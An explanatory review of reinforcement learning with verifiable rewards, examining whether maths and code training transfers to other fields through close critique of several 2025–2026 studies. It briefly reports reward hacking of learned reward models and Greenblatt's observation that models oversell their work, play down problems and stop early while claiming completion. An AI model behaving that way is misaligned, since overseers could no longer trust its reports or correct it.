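# Whether skills learned from verifiable rewards transfer to open-ended tasks and produce specialised AI models

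## Checkable rewards, judged tasks and the question of transfer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model solves a maths problem or writes code, the program marks the result right or wrong, and training makes answers like the right ones more likely. RLVR became a standard stage in building large language models during 2025, and the resulting models are very strong at mathematics and programming. However, most of what people ask of a language model, such as writing a business plan or a short story, cannot be checked this way, so a person, or a model standing in for one, has to judge the result.

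Researchers disagree about how far skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to judged tasks. Training on mathematics and code could produce one broadly capable model if the skills transfer well. Otherwise, it produces models that are strong only on checkable tasks, and every other field needs its own training.

### Three ways to train a pretrained model further

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The pretrained model can continue a passage but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set out the method that shaped the field for the next two years.

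Their team at OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Forty contractors wrote the examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The team then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors ranked the model's outputs on some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. A reward model scores a whole response without comparing it to a reference answer. The team then trained the language model on 31,000 prompts to produce answers with high scores. The contractors preferred the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

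A reward model is only a guess at what people like, and the guess is good only for text resembling what it learned from. A model under training can drift into odd answers that score well and please nobody, a failure known as reward hacking. RLHF therefore usually maximises the score minus a penalty:

reward-model score − β × KL

Here KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting point, and β sets the price of moving.

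RLVR keeps this scheme but replaces the reward model with a verifier, which checks whether an answer matches the reference or passes the tests. In the simplest case, as defined in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. Some verifiers are small language models, which helps when a right answer can take many forms. The paper also uses one of these, which gives +1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 when it finds no final answer. Unlike a reward model, it still compares the answer with a reference.

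### One training step, with numbers

Take a maths problem whose answer is 204. The model writes eight answers, with some randomness so that they differ. Two end in 204 and six do not. The verifier gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each answer then gets an advantage, which is its own reward minus the mean:

- right answers: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
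- wrong answers: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answers, with a weight of 0.75, and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong answers, with a weight of 0.25. A limit keeps each update small. At a common setting of 20%, a token that had a probability of 0.50 gets no further push once it reaches 0.60.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced this method as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second large network to estimate the expected reward on each problem. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves a great deal of memory and computation. The original version also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 in the worked example, which gives roughly +1.73 and −0.58. This division gives extra weight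 to problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this extra weight as a bias and removes the division, and the worked example follows that simpler version.

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the size of the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when half the answers are right. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

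The reward also applies to the whole answer, so a sound step in a wrong answer becomes less likely along with the mistake that ruined it. The habits that tend to produce correct answers are favoured over the rest only after very many answers. Some of those habits, such as rechecking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working, could be useful far from mathematics, but a trick for one family of equations could not. Much of the disagreement about transfer is about which kind of habit the training mostly strengthens.

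GRPO and RLVR often appear together, but GRPO is a method for turning rewards into model updates, while RLVR concerns where the rewards come from. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, used GRPO with rewards from a trained reward model.

### Where RLVR came from and why laboratories favour it

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which presents an openly documented set of models from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name RLVR. It described the method as a simplification of earlier work that trained models on their own correct solutions or on feedback from running code. Its version used PPO, a reward of 10 for a correct answer, and about 30,000 prompts. The gains were modest and narrow. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the average over the whole test suite rose from 64.4 to 64.8.

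Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) had reported results from a much larger effort. Its new model, o1, learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that OpenAI published little about how the training worked. Outsiders who describe o1 as an RLVR model are therefore inferring it.

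In January 2025, DeepSeek explained most of what had been unclear. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described training a pretrained model, without any SFT, by GRPO on mathematics, code and logic. The model wrote 16 answers per question and was rewarded only for correct results and for keeping to a set format. Its accuracy on the same AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By the end of that year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a review that Willison (2025) quoted.

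Cost explains much of the enthusiasm for checkable rewards. DeepSeek's run took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total. Many were thousands of tokens long, and no team of contractors could have read them all. Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that with human graders, a model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to mark, and harder tasks need graders who are harder to find. With automatic grading, the main limit is computing power, which the large companies have.

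Verifiers are also harder to fool than reward models, though not impossible to fool. DeepSeek's researchers kept learned reward models out of the reasoning training because they had seen models exploit them. They later used a preference-based reward to make the finished R1 more helpful, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that training stage, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. A fixed rule also does not lose accuracy as the model changes, which is why *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* could drop the KL penalty.

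### Checkable and judged tasks

A checkable task is one whose result a program can mark right or wrong, such as solving a competition maths problem with a numerical answer or writing a function that must pass a set of tests. Judged tasks have no answer key. They include writing a eulogy, devising a marketing strategy and advising someone who is thinking of leaving a job.

Toner showed that being checkable and having a definite answer are separate properties. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding out takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that must meet a list of formal constraints has no single correct version, yet a program can test many such constraints instantly. Training depends on whether the model can practise. Karpathy, in an earlier post that Willison (2025) excerpted, listed three conditions: the model can start a fresh attempt,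 it can make a great many attempts, and an automatic process can reward each one. The chemistry question does not meet the second condition.

Many real tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that need human judgment. In a legal memo, a program can confirm that the cited cases exist and that the quotations match the published text, but a lawyer has to assess whether the argument would persuade a judge. Half of the Tülu 3 prompts were similarly mixed, asking for ordinary writing under a constraint that a program could test, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The verifier rewarded only meeting the constraint, so the model practised writing without any signal about its quality. A gain in "instruction following" after such training is a gain in meeting checkable constraints.

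The line between checkable and judged tasks also shifts as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) describes giving the same research-reproduction task to 12 models from a three-year span. The earliest models' attempts were so far off that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked uncheckable.

### One general model or many specialists

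Toner wrote that the outlook for AI progress depends on which other fields let developers grade hard problems automatically, and on how much improvement in graded fields carries over to the rest. She guessed that automatic grading would spread to a few more fields, covering a small part of what people want from AI, and that the resulting skill would let models master much else from small hand-made datasets. Karpathy was less hopeful about tasks that can't be checked. In the longer text of his post carried by MarketNews, he wrote that they have to improve through generalisation ("fingers crossed") or through weaker means such as imitation. He blamed this for the "jagged" profile of current models, which excel at puzzles but lag on creative and strategic work.

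Breadth can also come from coverage, where a company trains on every field it cares about. It can train a specialist for each field and combine them into one model, which *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) found was becoming more common among that year's releases, or it can route each request to whichever model suits it. Users may be unable to tell coverage from transfer, but forecasters need to, because coverage takes separate work in each field and transfer does not.

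In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated the gap using the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he put the horizon at about 20 times that on the standard task suite of METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. He had expected a factor of four. These are one researcher's estimates from his own trials and public demonstrations. They do not isolate transfer, because easy checking lets the company train on such tasks and also lets the model keep testing and repairing its work during the task. His impressions of models' "taste" and "judgment" are more relevant to transfer. He thinks both are poor in many fields, improve more slowly than other abilities, and do not carry over well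 from one field to another.

Fast progress might not need transfer if AI research is itself checkable. Greenblatt called such research "pretty verifiable" in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt*. He was more guarded in his written account, where he noted that most machine-learning research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or a fair amount of judgment.

Transfer also matters to people who oversee AI systems, because some plans for AI safety rely on AI agents to do safety research, much of which nobody can reliably grade. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that human approval of such work does not show it is correct. One remedy is to train the agents on tasks that people can supervise and rely on transfer to the others. Someone would then have to predict how well the training transfers, because nobody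 can measure the result directly. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that safety research could fall behind capabilities research because it may have fewer tasks whose outcomes can safely serve as feedback.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt reported that models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He saw this mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or not easily checked by a program, where a supervisor is also least likely to notice.

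### What counts as transfer, and who does the judging

Transfer is a change, for better or worse, in performance on tasks of a kind absent from the training. Whether a result counts as transfer therefore depends on what counts as a different kind of task. *DeepSeekMath* trained on two sets of English maths problems and classed all its other benchmarks as "out-of-domain". On two of them, both made up of Chinese maths problems, scores rose from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%. This is transfer in a limited sense, since the training and test problems were all mathematical. Code differs more from mathematics, but it still has a verifier. Success in either case does not establish that skills transfer from mathematics to legal argument, which has no such verifier.

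A fair test also requires comparing the same model before and after training, and knowing what the training contained. For example, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on checkable tasks. The model performed poorly at writing and open-domain questions, which DeepSeek attributed to the narrow training. R1 writes well, but DeepSeek had also trained it with writing examples and a preference-based reward, so its writing is not evidence of transfer from checkable tasks.

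Most benchmarks called "open-ended" use another language model to score responses. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two of the most common, a model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as their main judge. Models also take the place of human judges in training. DeepSeek trained R1's "helpful" reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that one of its earlier models had compared.

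Model judges are cheap and can assess any kind of answer, but, as Toner warned, nothing guarantees that their verdicts match what people care about. They can favour whichever answer comes first, or the longer one. To counter this, DeepSeek's researchers had the judge compare each pair four times in random order and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers, while AlpacaEval 2 offers a length-corrected score. Even with these corrections, if a reward model shapes the training and a similar model scores the test, a higher score may partly reflect preferences that the two models share.

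OpenAI had people compare GPT-4o's answers to difficult open-ended prompts with those of o1-preview, an early version of o1. The raters, who did not know which model had written which answer, preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks.

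## Comparing released models before and after training

One way to look for transfer is to give the same tests in several fields to a model trained with RLVR and to the version it started from. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with 18 openly available models in *Breaking Barriers*, then trained three of their own as a check. They concluded that gains transfer between mathematics and code but mostly do not transfer to fields such as law and medicine. All their tests have answer keys, so the study measures transfer from one checkable subject to another. Its averages also depend heavily on a few unusual models.

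### How the study chose and scored its models

The team started with 466 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Each had at least ten likes in April 2025 and a description that mentioned reasoning or chain of thought. A language model filtered the list, and the researchers then narrowed it to 31 models that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The team picked 12 of these that had published training data, had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and were built from models that could already follow instructions. It then added a 3-billion-parameter (3B) model called Absolute Zero Reasoner and larger versions of the chosen models, up to 32B.

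Seven of the 16 benchmarks test programming and four test mathematics. The other five test what the authors call knowledge-intensive reasoning: two cover medicine, and the rest cover law, finance and checking statements against a table. The change in a field pools all its questions:

change = Σ nₜ × (accuracy after − accuracy before) / Σ nₜ

Here nₜ is the number of questions in benchmark t, multiplied by the number of times each model answered each one. A benchmark with thousands of questions therefore counts for far more than a small one.

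### Structured and unstructured reasoning

Hu and colleagues call reasoning structured when a solution follows deterministic logical steps and needs precise syntax and formal meaning, as in mathematics and code. Unstructured reasoning has no fixed sequence of operations and no well-defined notation for its intermediate steps. It requires broad knowledge, interpretation and a tolerance for ambiguity, as when someone weighs conflicting evidence in a long document. The five knowledge-intensive benchmarks represent unstructured reasoning.

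An unstructured task in this sense may not need a judge to grade it. A question about a contract may take interpretation, but a program can mark the answer if the only options are yes and no. None of the 16 benchmarks requires writing a legal memo or a treatment plan.

To test the distinction, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 questions from the benchmarks and had GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning, for example as planning, setting up, executing or verifying. They compared the mix of labels in each pair of fields using the Jeffreys divergence:

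J(p, q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of label i in the two fields, and J is zero when the two mixes of labels are identical. J was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive field, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge-intensive field. Mathematics therefore falls between the other two, so the split into two kinds of reasoning is rough.

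### A few models drive the averages

On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the field a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. The typical model changed less, with medians of about +1.7 and −2.5, and eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own field. Thirteen improved more, or declined less, in their own field than outside it, but the median gap was about 2.5 points, compared with a mean of 6.07.

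| Model | Trained on | Change in trained field | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero 7B | Code | +30.12 | −23.31 |
| Absolute Zero 14B | Code | +25.01 | +24.34 |
| Skywork-o1 8B | Code, mathematics | +6.96 | −26.41 |
| Fino1 8B | Finance | −3.84 | −27.89 |
| Thespis 8B | Chat | −26.01 | −4.73 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Mathematics | +5.40 | +1.67 |
| Open-RS3 1.5B | Mathematics | −0.59 | −0.34 |

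Removing the two larger Absolute Zero models turns the mean gain in the trained field into a loss of 0.2 points, while removing Thespis as well results in a gain of 1.5 points. Outside the trained field, removing the three models that lost more than 20 points raises the mean change from −3.19 to +1.3 points, and removing the 14B Absolute Zero model as well lowers it to −0.3. The team's significance tests don't show whether this kind of training usually has such effects, because they only test whether a particular model changed.

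Some of the largest changes in score probably reflect the form of the answers more than the reasoning. On a basic programming benchmark, the starting models for Absolute Zero scored 67.3% at 3B, 0.5% at 7B and 5.0% at 14B. The larger models probably gave answers in a form the grader could not read, and training fixed that, since they can hardly have been so much worse at programming than the 3B model. Training seems to have had the opposite effect on Skywork-o1, whose score on the table-checking benchmark, where the answer is true or false, fell from 64.2% to 7.1%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

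The average result also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Hu and colleagues cite the 7B Absolute Zero model as evidence that reinforcement learning itself causes poor transfer, since the model trained on almost no outside data. However, the model improved on six of the nine benchmarks outside programming, rising from 11.4% to 80.1% on grade-school mathematics. Its average change is negative because it fell from 61.7% to 17.5% on LegalBench, a very large set of legal questions.

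The 14 models trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on the five knowledge-intensive benchmarks. This contrast is the study's main evidence that structured skills do not transfer to unstructured tasks. The average loss is small partly because large gains and losses cancelled out. Skywork-o1 fell on all five benchmarks, while the 14B Absolute Zero model rose on all five.

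Five of the 14 models allow a cleaner comparison because they were all trained from the same 1.5B model, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. That starting model scored 58.6% on LegalBench, and the five scored between 55.8% and 61.7%. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the starting model scored 61.6% and the five scored between 61.4% and 66.8%. Scores on the other medical test mostly fell slightly. In finance, four models improved by between one and six points, while the fifth, ZR1, fell from 52.0% to 26.6%. Apart from that drop, training on mathematics and code changed these scores little.

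### Three models trained from one starting point

Released models differ in data, algorithm and length of training, so the team trained three copies of the same 1.5B model by GRPO with identical settings, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. All three used right-or-wrong rewards. Even the knowledge-intensive problems had reference answers that a program could compare with the model's answers.

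The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 on other subjects. It improved on most of the programming tests, while the copy trained on code fell from 74.7% to 70.0% on grade-school mathematics. Both scored lower on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks after training. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems got worse at them but improved slightly at mathematics, by a point or less on three of the four tests and by 4.4 points on AIME.

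The paper suggests from these results that unstructured reasoning contains structured reasoning as a component, so transfer runs only one way. The results are limited evidence for such a broad claim, because nearly all of the loss in the knowledge-intensive field came from the finance benchmark. The score there fell from 52.0% to 44.7% after mathematics training and to 41.4% after knowledge-intensive training, while LegalBench stayed within half a point of its starting score in all three copies. The training problems covered many subjects and may have had little in common with these finance questions.

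The team also trained the mathematics copy for twice as long and tested it every 100 steps:

| Training steps | Mathematics | Other fields | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.74 | −0.31 | 2.06 |
| 600 | +4.53 | −0.92 | 5.45 |
| 1,200 | +4.72 | −1.47 | 6.19 |

The gap grew with training and then levelled off. Most of it came from improvement in mathematics, and the loss elsewhere never exceeded 1.5 points. Scores can differ by more than that between runs. After one pass through the data, the original mathematics copy scored 87.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The longer run scored 72.6% at the same stage, below the starting model's 84.2%.

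Starting from a different model changed the result. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the same mathematics problems, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 in other fields. They count this as equally poor generalisation because the gap between the two gains was 5.06 points, close to the earlier 4.94. But the gain in other fields is transfer in the ordinary sense.

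### What before-and-after comparisons can show

Comparing released models shows what happened to models that people actually use, but it cannot isolate which part of the training was responsible. Many of the 18 models had trained on several fields, and some had probably received other training besides the reinforcement learning under study. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano, which the study lists as trained on instruction following, went from 2.9% to 56.2% on AIME, and instruction-following training alone is unlikely to explain that gain. Regressions can also disappear before release. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) found that a late round of distillation, in which a model learns from teacher models, can restore scores that may have slipped during specialised reinforcement learning.

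The starting models also limit the conclusions. Most could already reason at length or follow instructions, often because they had been trained to imitate a stronger model, and the comparison doesn't measure what they had learned by then. The models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the far larger models that companies now sell.

Limits on answer length are another problem. An answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong, so a score at a given limit is a product of two things:

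accuracy = share of answers finished × accuracy among finished answers

Training can raise a model's score by teaching it to finish more answers within the token limit, even if the answers it finishes are no more accurate. For example, a model that finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right scores 30%. If it learns to be brief and finishes 80%, still getting half right, it scores 40%. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from finishing more or fewer answers.

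Training can also make answers longer, which can make a trained model look worse under a tight token limit. Yang therefore recommends testing at or above the limit used in training. Hu and colleagues gave every model about 16,000 tokens regardless of its training. This limit might explain why DeepCoder-14B, trained on code, fell from 34.5% to 23.8% on a set of olympiad programming problems. It might also explain why knowledge-intensive training helped with mathematics, if the model learned to finish sooner. Accuracy scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the limit caused either result.

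### Whether larger models transfer better

Hu and colleagues also claim that larger models generalise no better. They compared sibling models of different sizes and found that the larger one's gain in the trained field was 9.56 points higher on average, and its change in other fields was 7.98 points higher. The second figure suggests that the larger models transferred better, but Hu and colleagues again base their conclusion on the gap between the trained field and the others, which was 1.58 points wider for the larger models.

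Neither reading is secure, and the study leaves the effect of size open. Three of the six pairs behind these averages come from the Absolute Zero family, whose starting scores are implausible. In the finance pair, the smaller model was built on Llama and the larger one on Qwen. In the other two pairs, the larger model did worse outside its field. DeepCoder's change was +4.01 at 1.5B and −5.68 at 14B, while that of OREAL, which was trained on mathematics, was +8.44 at 7B and −0.04 at 32B. The study's explanation is overfitting, but DeepCoder-14B also got worse at code, the field it was trained on. OREAL-7B's gain includes a jump from 20.4% to 80.9% on basic programming, which again looks like the result of a repaired answer format.

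### Comparisons on larger models in 2026

Yang's 20 models range from 1.5B to 32B parameters, but only two are larger than 7B. All had trained on competition mathematics, and Yang also tested them on physics, which made up about 1% or less of nearly every disclosed training mix. In 16 of the pairs, the starting model finished almost all its physics answers within the training limit. In all 16, the trained model's finished answers were right more often, which added an average of 3.2 points to the physics score. This result is more consistent than any in the earlier study, but physics problems have definite answers and require a lot of mathematics.

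The starting model still matters at 12B to 14B parameters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning can therefore lower a model's scores on other tasks, even if it generalises better than SFT, as Huan and colleagues suggested in 2025.

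Comparisons in medicine extend to much larger models, but they are less controlled, because the reasoning and ordinary versions of a model can differ in much more than RLVR. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models and compared the two versions in several model families on medical questions with answer keys. The reasoning version usually did better, except in the Ministral family, where it did worse on almost every dataset. On the knowledge questions in *Encyclo-K* (2025), the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B did better than the ordinary version in some fields and worse in others.

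Very few before-and-after comparisons include a test scored by a judge. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a 32B model whose data and intermediate versions the Allen Institute for AI published. Longer reinforcement learning raised the model's scores in mathematics, logic and instruction following and left most others about the same, but lowered its score on the judged test, AlpacaEval 2, by about 5 points. However, about a fifth of the training prompts were general chat, and a language model scored the responses to them, so the drop cannot be attributed to checkable tasks alone.

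A study that uses only tests with answer keys, like that of Hu and colleagues, can also miss an improvement. Baichuan M3 is a medical model built on the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. On the *Medmarks* tests with answer keys, its average win rate against other models was 0.598, slightly below the original model's 0.603. On the open-ended medical tasks, which language models judged, it scored 0.568, up from 0.516 for the original.

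## Training on one checkable subject and testing on others

Released models differ in too many ways to show what caused a gain or a loss. A cleaner test is to train copies of one model on a single subject and compare them on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and concluded that reinforcement learning produces skills that transfer, while SFT often makes a model forget its general abilities. Later work casts doubt on the claim about SFT, and in experiments with other subjects, the effects of reinforcement learning range from large gains to severe losses.

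### An audit of released models

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 released models on three groups of benchmarks. The first group was mathematics, and the second covered programming, science, planning and medical exams. The third, which they called "non-reasoning", covered answering questions about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following checkable instructions (IFEval) and spotting made-up facts (HaluEval).

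They reported transfer results for 15 trained models. All nine SFT models got worse on the non-reasoning tests, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning improved. However, seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already tuned to follow instructions, while all six reinforcement-learning models started from pretrained models, which had less instruction-following ability to lose. On IFEval, the SFT model OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0% to 47.7% and the reinforcement-learning model SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4% to 48.4%, so they ended up with almost equal scores. DAPO-Qwen-32B, the only reinforcement-learning model that got worse, had the highest starting IFEval score of the six and fell from 83.8% to 59.8%.

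One pair of models in the audit allows a fairer comparison, because both started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on the same questions from many subjects. Reinforcement learning raised the IFEval score from 69.2% to 72.0%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 31.7%.

### One model trained on mathematics in two ways

For their own experiment, Huan and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on 47,000 maths problems. Two copies learned by SFT from solutions by the larger Qwen3-32B that had correct final answers. One imitated solutions with a long thinking stage, and the other imitated solutions without one. The third copy learned by GRPO, with 16 answers per problem. All three went through the data about one and a half times.

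| Test | Start | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
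| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The reinforcement-learning copy improved on all 12 tests. The SFT copy with thinking came close to it in mathematics and science, but got worse at programming and on every non-reasoning test.

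Some of those losses probably come from the form of the answers. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would score far above 2.3%. Huan and colleagues also tested Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B, whose thinking stage users can switch on or off. Turning thinking on lowered its score from 70.7% to 5.5% on HaluEval and from 90.5% to 42.9% on IFEval. The weights were identical, so the model can't have forgotten anything. The SFT copies may have lost points in the same way.

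### The Transferability Index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. They first compute the average relative gain in each group of benchmarks:

ΔR = average of (score after − score before) / score before

The index then compares the gain in another group with the gain in mathematics:

index = 100 × ΔR(other group) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 50 means the relative gain in the other group was half as large as in mathematics, and a negative index means performance in the other group got worse. The reinforcement-learning copy scored 29.3 on the non-reasoning group, because its relative gains averaged 51.6% there and 175.9% in mathematics. The non-reasoning gains were 182% on CoQA, 9.3% on MC-TACO, 1.2% on IFEval and 14.0% on HaluEval.

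CoQA accounts for most of this. The starting model scored only 10.0% on it, so a rise of 18.2 points is a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the average relative gain is 8.2% and the index falls to 4.6.

A small gain in mathematics distorts the index even more. The SFT copy without thinking has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, by far the highest in the study, although it got worse at programming and medical questions. Its relative gain in mathematics was only 18%, while its score on ACPBench rose from 10.7% to 69.3%. Excluding ACPBench lowers its index to about −25, that of the reinforcement-learning copy to about 15, and that of the SFT copy with thinking to about zero. Reinforcement learning still shows the most transfer, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

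Several printed figures also do not match the scores they summarise. The paper gives the reinforcement-learning copy an average of 60.0 for other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0. Its index for other reasoning should be about 84, not 79.6, and that of the SFT copy with thinking should be about 86, not 68.6. By the corrected indices, SFT transferred slightly better than reinforcement learning to other reasoning, again mostly because of ACPBench. Two models in the audit had a starting score of zero on AIME, so the formula divides by zero and their reported indices must come from some other calculation.

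The raw scores are a better guide than the index. They show that reinforcement learning on mathematics clearly improved performance in science and programming, and slightly improved instruction following and medical knowledge.

### How far training moved the model

Huan and colleagues also measured how much each copy had changed internally. They recorded its hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next), reduced them to two dimensions, and calculated how far their average position had moved from the starting model's.

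| Copy | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

Reinforcement learning moved the model least in every group. But on the non-reasoning tests, the SFT copy with thinking moved almost the same distance, and it averaged 21.1% while the reinforcement learning copy averaged 53.2%. This kind of drift therefore doesn't explain the difference in scores.

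The output probabilities differed more clearly. The KL divergence from the starting model was 0.084 on MATH-500 and 0.019 on IFEval for the reinforcement-learning copy, compared with 0.372 and 0.283 for the SFT copy without thinking. The team also measured how highly the starting model would have ranked each token that a trained copy wrote. The average rank shifted by 0.98 places after reinforcement learning and by 10.6 after SFT. In one example, a resignation email, 14 tokens shifted after reinforcement learning and 158 after SFT, including many uses of "Wait". The SFT answer also contained thousands of tokens of repetitive thinking, so it had more tokens that could shift.

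Reinforcement learning probably changes the model less than SFT does because the model learns from answers it wrote itself, whereas SFT trains it to imitate text from another model. A revised abstract of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies "on-policy" training, in which a model learns from its own current outputs, as the key mechanism behind transfer, whether the signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. The source of the training answers may therefore be the important choice. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics left a more even mix of skills than SFT did, though gains outside mathematics were limited.

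### What changes when SFT lasts longer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that SFT on mathematics can transfer well if it lasts long enough. They also started from Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained it on 20,480 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model had made a large gain in mathematics and limited gains in science and programming, but had got worse on IFEval, which is much the same pattern Huan and colleagues saw.

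Ren and colleagues then continued training for eight passes. Most scores dipped, recovered and then rose above those of the starting model. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, GPQA from 44.1% to 63.3% and IFEval from 64.2% to 68.9%. All three gains are larger than those of the copy that Huan and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. The two studies ran their tests differently, and Ren and colleagues didn't train a reinforcement-learning copy of their own, so the comparison doesn't establish which method transfers better, but the gains do show that SFT doesn't always transfer poorly.

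When the number of training steps was fixed, repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. But too much training, with 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, lowered most scores, including those in mathematics.

The one-pass run also supports the suspicion about answer formats. It scored 75.2% on HaluEval, while Huan and colleagues' SFT copy with thinking scored 2.3%. Both studies used the same starting model and teacher, so much of the gap probably comes from how the teams ran the test.

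The results also depended on the quality of the solutions and the strength of the model. Training on solutions from NuminaMath, a lower-quality collection, cut the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. InternLM2.5-20B, a weaker model, improved in science and programming after training on the good solutions, but fell from 51.1% to 46.9% on IFEval. Long thinking also made the trained models less safe, because they more often reasoned their way into answering harmful requests.

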